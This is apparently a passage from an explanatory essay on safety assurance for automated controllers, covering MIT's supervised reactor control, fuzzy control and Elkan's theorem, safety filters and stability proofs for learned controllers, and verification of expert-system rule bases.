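The constraint doesn't determine how to reach the target, so engineers could combine it with any method of choosing rod movements. *Apparatus and method for closed-loop control of reactor power*, a patent by Bernard, Henry and colleagues, describes a computer that calculates the two times about once a second and reviews each decision, whether from an automatic controller or a human operator, before the rod moves. If the time required equals or exceeds the time available, the computer holds the reactivity constant, then reduces it if that hasn't helped by the next check. Another version only warns the operator.

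The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, amended the reactor's licence to permit general use of this kind of control. According to *Issues in the Closed-Loop Digital Control of Reactor Power* (Bernard and Lanning, 1986), the reactor had previously relied on the characteristics of the equipment that moved the rod to avoid triggering the safety system. A controller with only a weak rod can do little damage, whatever it commands. The amendment let the reactor rely on the controller's design instead, so engineers could automate a stronger rod.

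The NRC had licensed the earlier form of the constraint, according to *An experimental comparison of reactor power controllers*. The engineers also drew up a protocol for testing other controllers under the supervision of the licensed one. Before a test, they prepared the cooling and safety systems for the full 5 MW. The new controller could then change the power over part of the normal range, usually between 1 and 4 MW. The licensed controller reviewed the new controller's decisions and intervened if one could take the power past a limit, usually 4.5 MW.

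An untried controller could therefore act as if it had full control of the reactor. The safety system remained separate and did not share sensors with the experiments. Controllers of this type still had a special status in 1999, when the contents list in NRC's *Enclosure to License Amendment No. 31* placed "Closed-Loop Control Systems" under the heading "Experiments".

### The fuzzy controller at MIT

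Ruan described MIT's fuzzy controller as the best-known use of fuzzy control in a reactor. In *Controller System to Aid Diagnostics*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear Power Plant Dynamics and Control* (2006), John Bernard explains that the team collected the operators' rules through questionnaires and observation, then turned them into 21 fuzzy rules. A reactor period of 90 seconds, for instance, was "short" to degree 1.0 and "too short" to degree 0.2.

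In *Design and Experimental Evaluation of a "Fuzzy" System*, Bernard, Ray and colleagues (1985) tested what the fuzzy logic contributed by comparing the controller with one that had the same structure but no fuzzy logic. The fuzzy version did better under degraded conditions, was less sensitive to measurement noise and moved the rod less. It also changed the power smoothly, without overshoot, and coped with external disturbances.

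One would expect the difference in rod movement from overlapping classes, because a reading that fluctuates around a boundary changes the command only slightly.

The fuzzy controller compared less well with an analytic controller, one based on equations for the reactor. According to Bernard's notes, the two were about equally accurate, though the analytic controller was slightly better and responded faster. The fuzzy controller was less sensitive to rapid noise and tolerated sensor failures better. It also handled a wide range of starting conditions, including some in which the reactor had not settled, but it was very difficult to maintain. The notes give no figures for these findings.

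In *Use of a rule-based system for process control* (1988), Bernard proposed keeping rule-based controllers as backups for analytic ones because they were generally more robust. He also thought they could help operators by giving reasons for the automatic controller's actions. The proposal makes sense for a reactor whose normal controller depends on calculated reactivity, because if a sensor fails and the calculation goes wrong, a less accurate controller that still works may be safer.

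The constraint probably supervised the fuzzy controller. Four months before the team presented the fuzzy results, Bernard, Lanning and Ray suggested using the constraint as an "experimental envelope" for testing other ways of controlling the reactor (*Use of reactivity constraints for the automatic control of reactor power*, February 1985). Bernard and Lanning later described supervision as the condition for testing novel controllers at MIT. But the study of rule-based control began in 1984, and some of its runs may have preceded the licence amendment.

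The NRC licensed the constraint-based controller for general use. An assessor could check that controller's equations without considering the 21 rules, so the approval is not evidence that the NRC found fuzzy logic acceptable for keeping a reactor safe.

### Safety filters for learned controllers

Reinforcement learning needs similar supervision. Zhao, Xun and colleagues write in *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* that reinforcement learning cannot ensure safety by itself, either during learning or afterwards. For a train, this means it cannot guarantee that its commands will always keep the speed below the limit.

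A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the plant, passing acceptable commands and replacing the others. It can change a single command slightly without taking control away from the learned controller, unlike a run-time assurance system that switches the whole plant to a backup controller.

A filter can use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the plant can still recover and zero when it can only just recover. The filter permits a command only if the value would not fall too quickly.

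For a train approaching a point it must not pass, a suitable number is the distance to that point minus the train's stopping distance, which is *v*²/(2*b*) at speed *v* with braking *b*. Suppose the train is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), is 150 metres from the point, and can always brake at 1 metre per second squared (m/s²). It needs 112.5 metres to stop, so the margin is 37.5 metres. If the filter lets the margin shrink by no more than half in each one-second step, the margin must be at least 18.75 metres after the next step.

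| Acceleration for the next second | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 m/s² | 15.5 m/s | 134.75 m | 120.1 m | 14.6 m |
| 0 | 15.0 m/s | 135.0 m | 112.5 m | 22.5 m |
| −1.0 m/s² | 14.0 m/s | 135.5 m | 98.0 m | 37.5 m |

If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the filter rejects it because the margin would fall to 14.6 metres, and substitutes the nearest command that meets the condition, about 0.24 m/s². Full braking leaves the margin at 37.5 metres, so the filter always has at least one acceptable command. Braking plays the same role here as reversing the rod at MIT.

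Shielding, a related method, checks commands against explicit safety rules. A simple shield for this train might require only that the margin stay above zero, so it would allow the acceleration of 0.5 m/s². One second later, though, even coasting would leave the train 0.9 metres less than it needs to stop, so the shield would have to make it brake. Both filters keep the train safe in this example, but the barrier function corrects it earlier and more gently.

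*How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (2023) proposes a shield for learned control of urban trains. The framework combines reinforcement learning with temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, such as "the speed never exceeds the limit". The shield acts after the learned controller chooses a command. The framework also includes a tree search, which compares commands by looking ahead at what could follow each one. It has to meet the timetable as well as the speed limit.

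Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake of Sophia University in Tokyo published another train controller with a filter in March 2026. According to Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026), their neural network retains information about earlier states of the train, which helps it allow for delays in the motors and brakes that a single speed reading does not reveal. The network learned first from examples of expert driving, then by trial and error. The filter overrides commands that could break a speed limit or leave the train unable to brake in time.

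The researchers tested the controller in simulations of sections about two kilometres long, with slopes, changing speed limits and required arrival times. It learned faster and performed better than four widely used reinforcement learning methods. Its energy use was comparable to the theoretical minimum they calculated by assuming ideal conditions. The university gives no figures for these comparisons and does not report how often the filter acted. Without that number, it is harder to tell whether the network had learned to drive safely or was relying on the filter to correct it.

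### When the model of the plant is wrong

The filter does not need a model of the controller, so it can supervise a neural network as well as a set of 21 fuzzy rules, but it does need a reliable model of the plant. According to the MIT patent, no command will ever trigger the safety system as long as the constraint is applied to it. A similar guarantee is possible for the train filter. Both guarantees depend on the accuracy of the equations and the measurements used in them.

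In the reactor example, suppose the computer uses a rod strength of 8.15 mbeta per second, but the rod can remove only 4 in its present position. The computer then starts the return with 16 seconds left, when the rod needs 35. For the train, suppose wet rails reduce the braking from 1 to 0.8 m/s². If the filter has let the train reach zero margin at 15.5 m/s, the train will stop 30 metres past the point. Engineers can protect against such errors by assuming a weaker rod or weaker brakes, but the plant then always operates more slowly.

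A controller with correct equations can still receive wrong measurements. In a 1987 test at Sandia National Laboratories, the MIT team raised the power of another research reactor from 570 watts to 500 kilowatts in under seven seconds. During the rise, one sensor reached the top of its range and stopped responding. The software detected this and relied on another sensor. Bernard and Lanning write that without this check, the controller would have kept withdrawing the rods to raise a reading that was already at its maximum.

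A model may also be unsuitable for a different plant. In MIT's equations, power rises and falls everywhere in the reactor at once, which is a good approximation for a small core. Bernard and colleagues note that large water-cooled power reactors would need equations that describe differences between parts of the core.

Even a correct calculation may not account for a later disturbance. In another test at Sandia, in 1989, engineers deliberately dropped one of three rods into the core while the controller was holding the power at 3 MW, which removed 400 mbeta of reactivity. The controller had no information about the drop, but it withdrew the other two rods and kept the power almost constant.

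Bernard and Lanning called this "most impressive" but warned that the power could have risen sharply if the missing reactivity had come back after the controller had compensated for it. The rod in the worked example would need about 47 seconds to bring 400 mbeta down to 20. The constraint covers only the reactivity that is present, not reactivity that might return suddenly. MIT's own controller therefore switched to manual operation after any sudden loss of reactivity and left the diagnosis to the operator.

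Engineers cannot use this practice if nobody can write a usable model. Without good equations for a cement kiln, for example, they could not reliably calculate how long the kiln would take to recover from a wrong command. They could train a neural network to predict this, but the safety argument would then depend on the network's accuracy in unusual conditions, for which it would probably have few training examples.

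Simulation can hide the same weakness. If a train's filter and its simulator use the same formula for braking, the filter will work perfectly in every simulated run, even if real trains brake less well than the formula predicts. Engineers need measurements from real trains, including on wet rails and with worn brakes, to test the formula.

They can make those measurements for a learned controller on a train or a small reactor. There are no comparable equations for the consequences of a general-purpose language-model agent's actions. If the agent changes a file under version control, a programmer can restore the earlier version. If it publishes a password, the company can replace the password within minutes but can't calculate how long it has before somebody uses the exposed one.

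## Stability proofs and the dispute over fuzzy logic

Engineers need a reliable model of the plant both to set effective limits on control actions and to prove stability. A stable system returns to its target after a disturbance, while an unstable one drifts away or swings ever more widely. For a plant with linear equations, control engineers could check stability with a short calculation, and they complained that fuzzy controllers came without one. The cement kiln, for instance, had no good equations for such a calculation.

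In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote that designers of fuzzy controllers gave up performance guarantees in exchange for more realism and better results in practice. By then, researchers in Japan had recovered the guarantees for some controllers by putting equations into the rules.

### Rules that contain equations

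Tanaka, Yoshida and Ohtake trace the idea to a 1985 paper by Takagi and Sugeno. In a Takagi-Sugeno model, the "if" part of a rule is still a fuzzy class, but the "then" part is a linear equation that predicts what the plant will do next. A model of a boiler might have one equation for low load and another for high load. At medium load both rules partly apply, and the model averages their predictions, weighted by how far each rule applies. Engineers can then design an ordinary linear controller for each rule and blend the controllers in the same way.

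Unfortunately, a blend of stable parts is not always stable. Tanaka and Sugeno (1992), in *Stability analysis and design of fuzzy control systems*, used an example with two rules:

- Rule 1: next error = present error − 0.5 × previous error
- Rule 2: next error = −present error − 0.5 × previous error

In matrix form these are A₁ = [[1, −0.5], [1, 0]] and A₂ = [[−1, −0.5], [1, 0]]. The second row of each matrix only makes the present error the previous error at the next step. Suppose the present error is 1 and the previous error was 0.

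| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Rule 2 only | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Rules 1 and 2 in turn | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −2 | 2.75 | 3.75 | −5.125 |

When one rule applies all the time, its second term mostly offsets its first, but when the rules alternate, the two terms have the same sign and add up. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which an error changes at each step, and a linear system is stable if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. The eigenvalues of A₁ and A₂ have a size of 0.71, so each rule is stable on its own. The product of the two matrices, which describes one step of each rule, has an eigenvalue of about −1.87, so the error changes sign and grows by 87% every two steps.

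Tanaka and Sugeno's condition excludes such cases. It requires a single measure of distance from the target, *V*, that shrinks at every step whichever rule applies. If *x* is the present error and *y* the previous one, the measure has the form

*V* = *ax*² + 2*bxy* + *cy*²

and must be positive everywhere except at the target. The three numbers make up the matrix P = [[*a*, *b*], [*b*, *c*]]. In matrix notation, AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P must be negative definite for every rule *i*, which means that *V* falls from any starting point. Mathematicians call such a measure a Lyapunov function.

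Rule 1 has one, with *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = 1. *V* is then the square of the present error plus the square of its latest change, and rule 1 halves it at every step, from 2 to 1 to 0.5. But one step of rule 2 from the same start raises *V* from 2 to 5.

No other choice of numbers works for both rules. At the start, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, *V* equals *a*. Rule 1 leads to *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, where *V* is *a* + 2*b* + *c*, so *V* falls only if 2*b* + *c* is negative. Rule 2 leads to *x* = −1 and *y* = 1, where *V* is *a* − 2*b* + *c*, so −2*b* + *c* must be negative too. Adding these two conditions shows that 2*c* must be negative. But *c* is the value of *V* when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which has to be positive, so no common P exists.

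When a common P exists, the stability proof also covers every blend of the rules. *V* is shaped like a bowl, so its value at a weighted average of two points is never higher than the larger of its values at those points. If each rule alone would lower *V*, any mixture of them does too.

### Automating the search for P

Engineers can find P by hand for two rules and three unknown numbers, but real designs are larger. When several rules apply at once, each controller also acts on parts of the plant model it was not designed for. A model with seven rules therefore has 49 pairings of a plant equation with a controller, and stability is guaranteed if a single P works for all of them.

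In the 1990s, engineers automated the search using linear matrix inequalities. These are requirements like the one on 2*b* + *c*, in which the unknowns are multiplied only by constants, never by each other. If two matrices meet the requirements, so does their average. The acceptable matrices therefore form a single region without gaps or dents, and a solver can move towards it without getting stuck. If no matrix is acceptable, the solver can usually show that the requirements contradict each other, as the calculation on paper did. Tanaka and colleagues describe a flurry of research on these methods.

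A failed search does not prove that the controller is unstable. Suppose the classes in the example have sharp edges, so only one rule applies at a time. If rule 1 applies when the last two errors have opposite signs, and rule 2 when they have the same sign, the system produces the growing swings in the table. If the designer swaps these conditions, the larger of the last two errors shrinks by at least half every three steps. The swapped version is stable, but the test rejects it too, because the test uses only the equations and not the conditions under which each rule applies. Later methods reduced this problem by taking the classes into account or by using several matrices, but they required larger calculations.

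The method also needs equations for the plant, so it was hardest to apply to plants like the kiln, where fuzzy control had been most useful. Stability analysis remained unusual in nuclear work as well. When Huang and colleagues reviewed earlier fuzzy controllers for reactors, they singled out a 1997 design by Arslan and Lee because it included a stability analysis, though one based on a different technique.

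### Elkan's theorem

Meanwhile, a separate dispute had begun over whether fuzzy logic was consistent. Elkan (1993) had presented an earlier version of his paper at an American artificial intelligence conference. The paper appeared to prove that a standard form of fuzzy logic reduces to ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. According to the review *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001), the paper won a prize and became infamous among fuzzy researchers.

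The theorem rests on four assumptions. Three are standard in fuzzy logic: "A and B" has the smaller of the two degrees of truth, "A or B" has the larger, and "not A" has 1 minus the degree of A. Elkan added the fourth, that logically equivalent statements must have the same degree.

The kiln from the first worked example shows the effect of this last assumption. In that example, "on target" had a degree of 0.25 and "rising" had a degree of 0.4. In ordinary logic, both statements below mean "if the kiln is on target, its temperature is rising".

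| Statement | Calculation | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| It is not the case that the kiln is on target and not rising | 1 − min(0.25, 0.6) | 0.75 |
| The temperature is rising, or the kiln is neither on target nor rising | max(0.4, min(0.75, 0.6)) | 0.6 |

If the two results must be equal, the two statements cannot have degrees of 0.25 and 0.4. Elkan applied the same requirement to their negations and showed that any two statements must have either equal degrees or degrees that add up to 1. So if one statement is completely true, every other statement must be completely true or completely false.

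*IEEE Expert* published the revised paper in 1994 with 15 replies. Lotfi Zadeh, who founded the field, answered that the equivalence was a disguised form of the law of excluded middle, which makes "A or not A" always true. Fuzzy logic deliberately drops that law. Dubois, Prade and Smets gave the example of a man 1.75 metres tall, who might be both "tall" and "not tall" to degree 0.5. Klir and Yuan considered the result trivial, since anyone can constrain a system by adding requirements to it. The 2001 review calls the theorem an "almost obvious fact", and *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) later gave simpler proofs.

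The critics were right that the theorem does not refute fuzzy logic. Elkan replied that an engineer simplifying a rule base might use such an equivalence without noticing. This is a practical warning, because replacing one of the kiln statements with the other would change the result from 0.75 to 0.6.

Two respondents from the University of Western Australia, de Silva and Attikiouzel, thought Elkan had been too mild. Suppose an aircraft has crashed and nobody knows whether a passenger survived. If someone gives "he is alive" a degree of 0.5, "he is dead" also gets 0.5, and fuzzy logic makes "he is both dead and alive" half true. The example shows the danger of using this arithmetic in an expert system that reasons about unknown facts, such as whether a pipe has broken. The kiln controller is not affected, because its degrees describe how well a word fits a known temperature.

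### Small controllers with little chaining

Elkan also offered an explanation for the success of fuzzy controllers. Most had fewer than 100 rules, and many had fewer than 20. Each rule went directly from measurements to commands, so errors could not build up through a chain of rules. The rules recorded simple links between inputs and outputs instead of a theory of how the plant worked. Designers could adjust the numbers in the rules gradually and see what each change did. Elkan thought these features were vital but fuzzy logic itself was not, because other rule-based methods with adjustable numbers should work equally well.

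If Elkan was right, fuzzy logic should have done worse in expert systems, where chains of inference are longer. He searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no expert system in regular use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to handle uncertainty. Several respondents named counterexamples, but he found that most were prototypes, programming tools or systems still in trials. The best known, a medical program called Cadiag-2, was in clinical trials.

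In his reply, Chandrasekaran described an experiment that supports Elkan's explanation. Researchers took Mycin, a 1970s medical expert system, and made the numbers for the strength of its rules much coarser. It solved the same cases just as well. The medical knowledge in its rules mattered more than the method of combining the numbers. The kiln example also supports this, since changing the interpretation of "and" barely altered the fuel cut.

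Other respondents gave fuzzy logic more of the credit. Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center argued that fuzzy controllers needed few rules because each fuzzy class covered a wide range of measurements, with smooth transitions between classes. He also pointed to layered controllers, including one for a helicopter, in which one set of rules fed another. Mamdani, whose fuzzy controller for a steam engine had started the field, wrote that designers could reshape a fuzzy controller's response in one region without disturbing the rest. But he denied that a product's success could show that the theory behind it was correct. Even Zadeh wrote that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, as a system of logic, "plays a very minor role in fuzzy control".

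This helped safety assessors, who could examine a small controller's commands without deciding whether fuzzy logic was a sound theory of reasoning. The advantage shrinks as controllers grow. With seven classes on each input, going from two inputs to six raises the number of rules from 49 to 117,649. Elkan expected larger fuzzy controllers to run into the same difficulties as other large rule-based systems. The philosopher Phil Serchuk later rejected Elkan's division between controllers and expert systems, but in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic* he still said that fuzzy researchers had to justify using the logic for vagueness and uncertainty.

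### Whether proofs or products persuaded engineers

The sociologist Claude Rosental studied the dispute over Elkan's theorem through observation, interviews and texts. In *Certifying Knowledge*, he describes people arguing over many restatements of the theorem, often with incomplete access to the proofs and counterproofs. On an internet forum, many readers thought the proof was wrong but disagreed about where the mistake lay. The explanation based on the excluded middle prevailed partly because respected researchers supported it, so even specialists did not settle the dispute over a short proof by logic alone. Elkan meanwhile narrowed his claim until his critics could largely accept it.

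Proofs had even less to do with the first industrial uses. F. L. Smidth's kiln controller and the Sendai subway were both in service years before Tanaka and Sugeno published their stability condition. Household products followed quickly. Scientific American's *What is 'fuzzy logic'?* describes fuzzy control in the 1980s as a huge industry in Japan and other countries, with products including vacuum cleaners, microwave ovens and video cameras. Many AI researchers still doubted that the reasoning behind fuzzy control was valid.

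In the West, the name itself was a problem. "Fuzzy Logic Has a Bad Name" is a heading in Michael Swaine's 1993 magazine column *Fuzzy Logic and Prejudice*. Elkan noted that the 1994 Honda Accord had a fuzzy controller in its automatic transmission, which the brochures called "grade logic", and he took this as a sign of resistance to the technology. Ronald Yager, another respondent, thought Honda simply knew that the word "fuzzy" does not sell cars. Western drivers bought the technique under another name without needing to see a proof.

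Some of the resistance was technical. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the computer scientist William Kahan objected that fuzzy systems average contradictory information, so designers have no incentive to resolve the contradiction. If one rule steers a robot to the left of an obstacle and another steers it to the right, the average sends it straight ahead. Kahan conceded that other design methods do not automatically expose contradictions either, but said that conventional control software consists of modules with specifications that engineers can test.

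On this evidence, working products did more than proofs to persuade manufacturers. But most of those products could do little harm. A faulty video camera takes a shaky picture, and its maker soon hears about it from customers. Camera sales are weak evidence that fuzzy control is safe in a reactor, where a dangerous fault might appear once in decades.

### A stable controller can still break a limit

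A stability proof does not show that a plant is safe either. Suppose a controller raises a boiler's pressure from a steady 6 bar to 10 bar, the pressure must never exceed 10.8 bar, and the error follows rule 1 from Tanaka and Sugeno's example. The next readings are 8, 10, 11, 11, 10.5, 10 and 9.75 bar. The pressure eventually settles at 10 bar, so the controller is stable, but two readings exceed the limit.

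The measure *V* can help engineers prevent this. Under rule 1 it never rises, and the square of the error can never exceed it. In the example *V* starts at 16, which guarantees only that the error stays within 4 bar. To keep the error within 0.8 bar, *V* must start at 0.64 or less, so the operator may raise the target by at most 0.8 bar at a time and must let the pressure settle in between. This restriction is cautious, since a step of 3.2 bar would just reach the limit. A safety filter, by contrast, checks the distance to the limit directly at every step.

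Stability is not always necessary for safety, either. A train whose speed swings between 40 and 50 km/h is uncomfortable but not dangerous if the limit is 60 km/h.

### What engineers can prove about neural controllers

The complaint about missing proofs has returned with neural networks. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), most learning-based controllers lack formal stability guarantees. The usual remedy extends Tanaka and Sugeno's approach by training one neural network to control the plant and another to compute *V*. A solver then searches a bounded region for any state in which *V* would not decrease. If there is none, engineers can identify a region of attraction, which is a set of starting states from which the plant always returns to its target.

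Near the target, *V* and its changes are almost zero, so a solver that allows small numerical errors may be unable to determine whether *V* is falling. Some earlier methods therefore failed to prove that the plant settles at the target. The 2025 method covers every state in the region it checks, including those near the target.

Network size limits what the solver can do. Many networks are built from units that are either off, with zero output, or on, with output that is a linear function of their input. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear controller, so the network resembles a Takagi-Sugeno controller with a separate rule for each pattern. Twenty units allow about a million patterns and 50 allow about 10¹⁵, although many never occur and good solvers rule out large groups at once. Designers can also reduce the solver's work by choosing a suitable network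 structure. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes networks whose structure guarantees that *V* is positive away from the target, so the solver has one fewer condition to check.

The number of state variables, such as positions and speeds, also matters. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), Wei and Khorrami tested their method on a ring of linked components, each described by one variable between −1 and 1. They reported the share of all possible states for which they could guarantee that the system stays within the proven region, and compared it with the share for a standard linear controller.

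| State variables | Neural method | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.88% | 60.45% |
| 4 | 30.47% | 22.40% |
| 6 | 6.06% | 4.31% |
| 8 | 0.85% | 0.55% |

Geometry explains part of this decline. The largest circle that fits in a square fills 79% of it, but the largest ball that fits in an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6%. A region with 0.85% of the volume can still extend over about half the range of each variable. The neural method also did better than the linear controller every time. But eight variables is few for an industrial plant, and Wei and Khorrami call verification with many variables an open challenge. For a general-purpose language-model agent, engineers have no list of state variables to start from and usually no single target for the system to return to.

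Every proof of this kind also depends on a model of the plant. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a neural controller uses a magnet to hold an iron ball at a chosen height. Three variables describe the system, and its physics is well known. A solver confirmed that the controller is stable throughout the region checked, and in simulation the ball settled at the chosen height.

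*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability problem for a four-rotor drone that moves in two dimensions. The drone's equations contain trigonometric functions, which many solvers handle poorly, so the problem's organisers trained a small neural network to imitate the drone. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilises this network. To apply the result to the drone, engineers also need to know how far the network can differ from the drone and whether the proof still holds with an error of that size.

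## Readable rules and the checking of rule bases

A stability proof needs equations for the plant, and most expert systems dealt with problems for which nobody had equations. Their supporters could instead point to rules that people could read and challenge one at a time, which is impossible with the weights in a neural network. A reactor engineer who has never written a program can read the rule "if the leak is inside the building and the refill pump cannot restore the level, then a pipe has broken" and object that a valve stuck open would give the same readings.

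Readable rules make a system safer only if readers notice the wrong ones and can work out what all the rules do together. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* cites a survey of developers in which the most common way of checking a system was to read through it, a method Preece considers arguably the least reliable.

### Faults a program can find

In static checking, a program compares an expert system's rules with one another without running the system. The eight rules below contain the faults that such programs look for. They belong to an invented adviser for a machine with a cooling pump. The adviser receives two readings, the machine's temperature (normal or high) and the coolant level (normal or low), and instructs the operator to run or stop the pump.

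1. If the temperature is high, then the machine needs cooling.
2. If the temperature is high and the coolant level is low, then the machine needs cooling.
3. If the machine needs cooling, then run the pump.
4. If the coolant level is low, then there is a leak.
5. If there is a leak, then the pump may run dry.
6. If the pump may run dry, then there is a leak.
7. If the pump may run dry, then stop the pump.
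8. If the temperature is normal, then the machine needs no cooling.

| Fault | Definition | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Possible readings lead to incompatible conclusions | With a high temperature and a low level, rules 1 and 3 run the pump while rules 4, 5 and 7 stop it |
| Subsumption | A rule adds conditions to another rule but reaches the same conclusion | Rule 2 adds nothing to rule 1 |
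| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not change the system's output; subsumption is one cause | Rule 2, and rule 8, whose conclusion no other rule uses |
| Circular chain | A series of rules leads back to its own starting point | Rules 5 and 6 |
| Missing case | Possible readings lead to no command | Both readings are normal |

Subsumption is harmless until somebody corrects rule 1 and forgets to correct rule 2. A circular chain can send an engine that works backwards from conclusions into an endless loop. If the level is normal, the engine may try to establish a leak with rule 6, which requires that the pump may run dry, and then turn to rule 5, which requires a leak. Redundancy, as Preece notes, typically means that the system is incomplete. No rule uses the conclusion of rule 8 because nobody wrote the rule "if the machine needs no cooling, then stop the pump", and that omission also causes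 the missing case.

Early checkers compared rules two at a time, looking for pairs with the same conditions but opposite conclusions. They would have missed the contradiction here, because rules 3 and 7 have different conditions and clash only when other rules trigger both. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, describes a more thorough method by Bellman and Walter, which traces each command back to the readings that produce it. The adviser runs the pump if the temperature is high and stops it if the level is low, so its rules contradict each other when both conditions are true and omit the case where both are false. In Bellman and Walter's own example, the method revealed a gap at a reading of exactly 6, because one rule covered readings above 6 and another covered readings below it.

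Ordinary logic is poor at exposing contradictions between rules. Under it, the eight rules are consistent and imply only that a hot machine never has low coolant, since otherwise the pump would have to run and stop at the same time. Rushby complained that the designers of checkers had not defined consistency precisely, and Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) later developed a formal definition.

The result also depends on the inference engine. If the engine stops at the first command it finds, the order in which it tries the rules determines whether the pump runs, and the contradiction stays hidden. Rushby proposed a test mode in which the engine would follow every successful path. Preece adds in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that static checks are weak for languages such as OPS5, whose programmers wrote rules much like the steps of a procedure. The prototype of ELEKTRA's checker used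 OPS83, a language from the same family.

### Consistent, complete and wrong

To repair the adviser, an engineer could delete rules 2 and 6, add the missing rule about stopping the pump, and change rule 3 to "if the machine needs cooling and the coolant level is normal, then run the pump". Every combination of readings would then lead to exactly one command. The last column of the table shows what happens if the engineer also swaps "run" and "stop" throughout the repaired rules.

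| Temperature | Coolant level | Repaired rules | Commands swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Normal | Run | Stop |
| High | Low | Stop | Run |
| Normal | Normal | Stop | Run |
| Normal | Low | Stop | Run |

The swapped version stops the pump when the machine is hot and runs it when there is too little coolant. It still passes every check in the previous section, because a checker treats "run" and "stop" as labels without meaning.

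The repaired version is dangerous too. When a hot machine is short of coolant, stopping the pump protects the pump but lets the machine overheat. The operator should shut the machine down, but the adviser has no command for that. A checker would miss this problem because it can only look for gaps among the readings and commands that the designers listed.

Preece, Talbot and Vignollet distinguish three properties of a system in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*. A complete system gives an output for every required input, and a consistent one never contradicts itself. A correct system agrees with some external standard, such as an expert's judgement or a record of what happened. A checker cannot find that standard in the rules.

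Static checks find real mistakes. A checker called COVER reported 10 anomalies in a NASA fault-diagnosis system with 170 rules and other objects. It reported 66 anomalies, including 40 conflicts, in a health-planning system from the UK Health Service with 405 objects.

To find out how much such tools miss, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet used three copies of a 207-rule system for managing satellite batteries. People with experience of debugging expert systems planted about 25 plausible mistakes, such as a wrong number or a missing rule, in each copy. The team then ran a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a program that generated test cases. Together the tools missed up to 39% of the mistakes in a copy. Fewer than 29% of the mistakes found were detected by more than one tool, so the tools complemented each other.

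### Rules as assembly language

Rushby doubted that rules were as readable as their supporters believed. He compared them to assembly language, the low-level code programmers used before they had better notations. Each line is a clear instruction to the machine, but a reader can't tell from it what the programmer had in mind. He said the main difficulty in maintaining a rule base was working out the overall effect of a proposed change.

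Rushby illustrated the problem with a toy program for packing groceries. One rule puts a small item into any bag that is not yet full, and a bag is full when it holds 24 small items. But a small item can weigh 2 pounds and a bag can break at 30, so a bag with 15 such items may break even though the rules allow nine more. Testing every order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ runs. Rushby found the fault with a few lines of arithmetic, by checking whether each rule could turn a safe bag into an unsafe one.

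For most expert systems, nobody could specify the best possible answer in advance, but engineers could often specify what the system must never do. Rushby called this the minimum competency requirement and thought engineers should try to prove that a system met it. For example, a program that plans how to load a military aircraft might not find the ideal arrangement, but engineers could try to prove that it never puts the aircraft's centre of gravity outside the permitted range. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, he wrote that for many systems the important question was "how badly can it fail?"

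Rushby also reported Pearce's comparison of two expert systems that diagnosed faults in a satellite's power supply. Engineers had written the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checker found seven problems in them, and the system diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults correctly. A program generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of how the power supply worked. The checker found no problems, the system diagnosed all 14 faults, and development took half as long. People could also examine the model, which was easier to understand than the rules.

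Rushby concluded that checkers addressed the symptoms of unreliable rule bases but not the cause. He advised engineers to abandon rule bases that had no causal model behind them, at least in critical applications. The comparison is small, but the advice is reasonable for equipment that somebody designed and can describe. It would have ruled out the rules for cement kilns, which had no such model, but a kiln operator had time to take over.

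### The nuclear industry's guidelines

Rushby quoted two other researchers, Green and Keyes, on a vicious circle in which nobody required developers to verify and validate expert systems because nobody knew how, and nobody learned how because nobody required it. The American nuclear industry tried to break this circle. In 1988 the Electric Power Research Institute published a first method, *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications*. It then joined the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in funding a larger programme, carried out by the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). SAIC's eight-volume *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (1995) contains the results.

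As part of the programme, researchers used telephone interviews, site visits and a literature search to survey how developers checked expert systems. SAIC found that checking was much less common for expert systems than for conventional software. Developers who did check almost always waited until they had finished the system and then tried it on whatever cases came to mind.

The researchers also collected 153 techniques for checking conventional software. According to SAIC, these worked for every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, which contained the rules that people could read and needed special tools.

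The user's manual contains 16 packages of guidelines. An engineer chooses one by answering three questions, which SAIC sets out in the volume explaining the packages:

- Is the project at the stage of requirements, design or implementation?
- Is the engineer testing the whole system, the knowledge base, the inference engine or the conventional software?
- How strict must the checks be, given the system's complexity and the consequences of failure?

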